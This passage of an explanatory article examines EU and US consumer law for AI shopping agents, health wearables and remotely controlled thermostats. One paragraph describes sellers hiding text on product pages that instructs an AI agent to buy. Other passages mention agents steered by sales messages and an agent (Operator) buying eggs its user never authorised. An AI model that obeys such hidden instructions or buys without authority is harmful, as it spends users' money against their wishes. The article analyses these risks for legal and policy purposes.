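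None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text, and Jones Day noted on 25 November that they had no timetable. *The Digital Fairness Act*, by the British trade association techUK, still described the measures as draft proposals on 4 December. The rules would apply 12 months after the final regulation enters into force, which may leave little time for businesses, since many would have to redesign their websites and apps.

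The Commission estimates that the measures together could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That figure includes the value of lost time and covers areas ranging from ticket sales to video games, so we can't tell from it how much the agent rules alone would save.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. This objection applies to Article 26, because its main protection is a confirmation, and people often approve requests without checking them. A provider could also word the first-use question so that most people choose full autonomy. The proposal's general ban on manipulative interfaces might prohibit this, but consumers who had made the choice months earlier would still have to realise that they could change it.

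### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to send an agent

A shopping agent also needs access to shops, and some shops don't want to give it. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, cancelled the injunction about three months before the Commission published its proposal.

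The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. According to William Fry, the court held, on the evidence it had at that stage, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. Perplexity's position therefore looks stronger than if the court had held that the company was accessing them. But the ruling concerned a temporary order under one statute. It doesn't require shops to admit agents, and Amazon may have other legal grounds for keeping them out.

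The ruling also doesn't decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. It may make things harder for users, since a seller could argue that a user who enters the shop through an agent also places the order. That would be a new argument under different law, and courts might reject it.

The EU proposal has a similar gap. It would stop businesses from making consumers use an agent, but it would not give outside agents a general right to access a shop's website. A consumer might therefore have to choose between using the shop's own assistant, which may favour the shop, and doing the shopping herself.

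### Manipulation by software, and of software

Article 5 of the AI Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only when these systems cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

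The thermostat that secretly raised a room's temperature over a winter would probably not fall under this ban. Its owner would have a bigger bill and a new preference for warmer rooms, but a court might not consider either a significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm, but the practice must be likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase or contract that she wouldn't otherwise have taken. A misleading upgrade offer can meet that test, but a slow temperature change may involve no such decision.

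Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban businesses from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists some designs that would always be illegal, including default settings that treat silence as consent to pay for a different quantity or product. A shopping service that by default replaces an unavailable pack of coffee with a larger one might break this rule, depending on what the customer had agreed to.

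Sellers can also target the agent. A product page might contain text, hidden from human visitors, that instructs an agent to buy. William Fry points out that Article 10 doesn't mention this, and that the general rules would help only if an agent's decision counts as the consumer's. The experiments with simulated shops found that a sales message or a better position on the page can change what an agent buys, so lawmakers have a practical reason to settle how the rules apply to agents before they finish the legislation.

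### When a purchase becomes health data

The GDPR restricts the use of data about a person's health, and businesses often need that person's explicit consent to use it. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "health data" broadly. In an October 2024 case about the online pharmacy Lindenapotheke, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the extra protection for sensitive data applies even if the information revealed is incorrect.

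A purchase of gluten-free bread is harder to classify. A shop that only records the sale probably has no health data. If its assistant labels the customer as having coeliac disease, the label very likely counts as health data, even though it would be wrong for about six out of seven buyers in the earlier example. The customer could ask for a copy of the label, have it corrected and object to its use, but only if she knows it exists.

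Washington State's My Health My Data Act reaches a similar result in plainer terms. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a shop that assigns customers a pregnancy score based on their purchases. The law covers that score, even though it does not normally cover a record of someone buying toilet paper. A company needs consent to collect health data unless it needs the data to provide what the customer requested, and customers can sue if it breaks the law. Customers in most other states have weaker rights, and the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies mainly to healthcare providers and insurers, not to shops.

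In the EU, the proposed Article 12 would also stop businesses from using health data to target advertisements through profiling. TLT's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this would apply to other sensitive data too, and the introductory text extends it to product rankings and recommendations. An assistant could then break the law by inferring a pregnancy from a customer's purchases and promoting prams.

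### An unwanted reorder

In the EU, customers can return most goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they often have to pay the return postage. The household with too much coffee can therefore send it back if it acts in time. If each reorder is a separate contract, the 14 days are counted separately for each delivery.

For a subscription with regular deliveries over a fixed period, however, the 14-day withdrawal period runs from the first delivery. The household in the earlier example would have its first full spare pack after about four months, long after that period had ended. It could still change or cancel future deliveries if the contract allowed it. The Digital Fairness Act would make it easier to leave contracts that renew automatically, but it wouldn't give the household a refund for coffee it already had.

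American law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so the household depends on the shop's policy. The household has a better claim if it never agreed to automatic orders. Federal law treats unordered goods sent by mail as a gift, and under the EU directive a customer doesn't have to pay for them. But the provider can usually show that someone ticked a box agreeing to automatic orders.

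The household could also dispute the payment. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of her credit card, but the use counts as authorised if the person who made it had real or apparent authority, or if the cardholder benefited. Geoffrey Fowler had logged in to Instacart to let Operator check prices, and he received the eggs. A card company might argue that he had given Operator access, and he could reply that he never let it buy anything. The rules also refer to a "person" using the card, and courts haven't settled how they apply to an AI agent.

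EU payment law requires a bank to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, but it is uncertain what counts as authorisation. CIOtrends reports that the Digital Fairness Act doesn't make clear how it relates to these payment rules.

A 2016 American ruling suggests that saved payment details don't amount to consent to every charge. A federal court found that Amazon had unlawfully billed parents for purchases that children made in apps, because it hadn't obtained the parents' informed consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, brought the case, which a parent with a small bill would have struggled to bring alone.

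A consumer may gain little from a claim against the assistant's provider. Under an EU directive that has applied since 2022, she can demand that a faulty digital service work properly, get a price reduction or end the contract. But a price reduction is worth nothing if the assistant is free. National law determines whether she can also claim the cost of unwanted goods the assistant ordered.

### A wrong health alert

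In the United States, the legal duties of a wearable's maker depend largely on what the maker claims the product does. If it claims that its software detects or treats a disease, the software is normally a medical device, which is why Apple needed FDA clearance for its hypertension alerts. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle isn't a medical device, and the FDA generally doesn't review low-risk wellness products, such as sleep scores, before they go on sale.

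Blood pressure estimates lie close to the boundary between wellness features and medical devices. In July 2025, the FDA warned the wearable company Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although Whoop presented it as a wellness tool. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to accept blood pressure estimates from some non-invasive sensors as a wellness feature, provided the maker doesn't offer them for diagnosis or treatment. The guidance isn't binding law, but it shows makers what the FDA intends to enforce. Users may see little difference between a reading meant for wellness and one meant for diagnosis, especially if the reading is high.

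The EU also looks at the maker's stated purpose when it decides whether software is a medical device. A new EU directive on liability for defective products provides for compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It expressly includes software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who worried for a week after a false alert would probably get nothing, but someone who developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder might have a claim if she could show that the watch was defective and caused it.

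Holding a manufacturer liable for a missed alert is even harder. The hypertension feature misses most cases, and Apple warns users that it can miss some. A user who had a stroke would need to show that her watch fell short of what people were entitled to expect, and the missed alert alone would not prove that. She would face similar difficulties under American state law on negligence and defective products.

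Her case would be much stronger if a fault had made an insulin pump give the wrong dose. She would have a physical injury, a record of the dose and perhaps a recall describing the defect, but she would still have to show that the fault had affected her own pump.

### A thermostat changed remotely

If an energy company turns down the heating under a programme that the resident joined, whether it acted lawfully depends mainly on what the contract allows. She may have accepted a lower temperature on winter evenings in return for a discount. Under EU law, a court can strike out an unfair term, such as one that lets the company change the service without a valid reason. It is less clear whether a court would strike out a term allowing a one-degree reduction, which a healthy adult may hardly notice but which could harm somebody frail.

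The GDPR gives people rights over decisions that software makes without human involvement, but only if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. People can usually ask for a human to review such a decision and can contest it. Lowering the heating from 20°C to 18°C for an hour is unlikely to qualify. Cutting an ill person's heating overnight might, though that argument is largely untested. The proposed Article 26 wouldn't help, because a change of temperature isn't a contract.

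To make any complaint, the resident needs to know what happened. Since September 2025, the Data Act has entitled users of connected products to get the data their use generates, free of charge, and to have it sent to another company. She could get the temperature readings and a record of her adjustments. The act doesn't generally cover conclusions that a provider derives from these data with its own complex software, so it may not entitle her to the estimate that she likes 22°C. She could request the estimate under the GDPR if it counts as personal data about her. California's attorney general similarly concluded in 2022 that the state's privacy law lets consumers ask to see a company's internal inferences about them.

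A provider can also change a device by ending support for it. In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission's staff examined Nest's decision to shut down the Revolv hub, a smart home controller. They warned that disabling a product could unjustifiably harm the people who had bought it, but closed the inquiry without taking action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and offered refunds. In the EU, the seller of a connected product is responsible for defects, including missing updates, for at least two years, though most people would expect a thermostat to last longer.

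### Harms with and without a remedy

The table applies the law in force and shows what the Digital Fairness Act would change in the EU.

| Harm | Remedy in the EU | Remedy in the US | Effect of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent buys something its user forbade | Return within 14 days; perhaps a payment refund | Perhaps a card refund; otherwise the shop's policy | A clearer record of what she allowed |
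| A subscription sends slightly too much | Usually only cancelling future deliveries | Usually only cancelling future deliveries | Easier cancellation |
| A hidden payment influences what an agent buys | A claim for misleading practices, if she finds out | Action by regulators, and claims under some state laws | Disclosure and confirmation each time |
| A shop infers an illness from purchases | Access, correction, objection and perhaps compensation | Strong in Washington, weaker in most states | No targeted advertising based on it |
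| A false health alert causes ordinary worry | Usually none | Usually none | None |
| A faulty pump injures its user | Compensation, if she can prove the cause | Compensation, if she can prove the cause | None |
| An energy company makes a home uncomfortable | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None |
| A device gradually changes what its user wants | Probably none | Probably none | Perhaps, if its interface manipulates her |

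The best legal remedies are for harms that people can show with a receipt or an injury. A household that has grown used to a warmer living room or more expensive coffee can show neither, and may not think it has been harmed.
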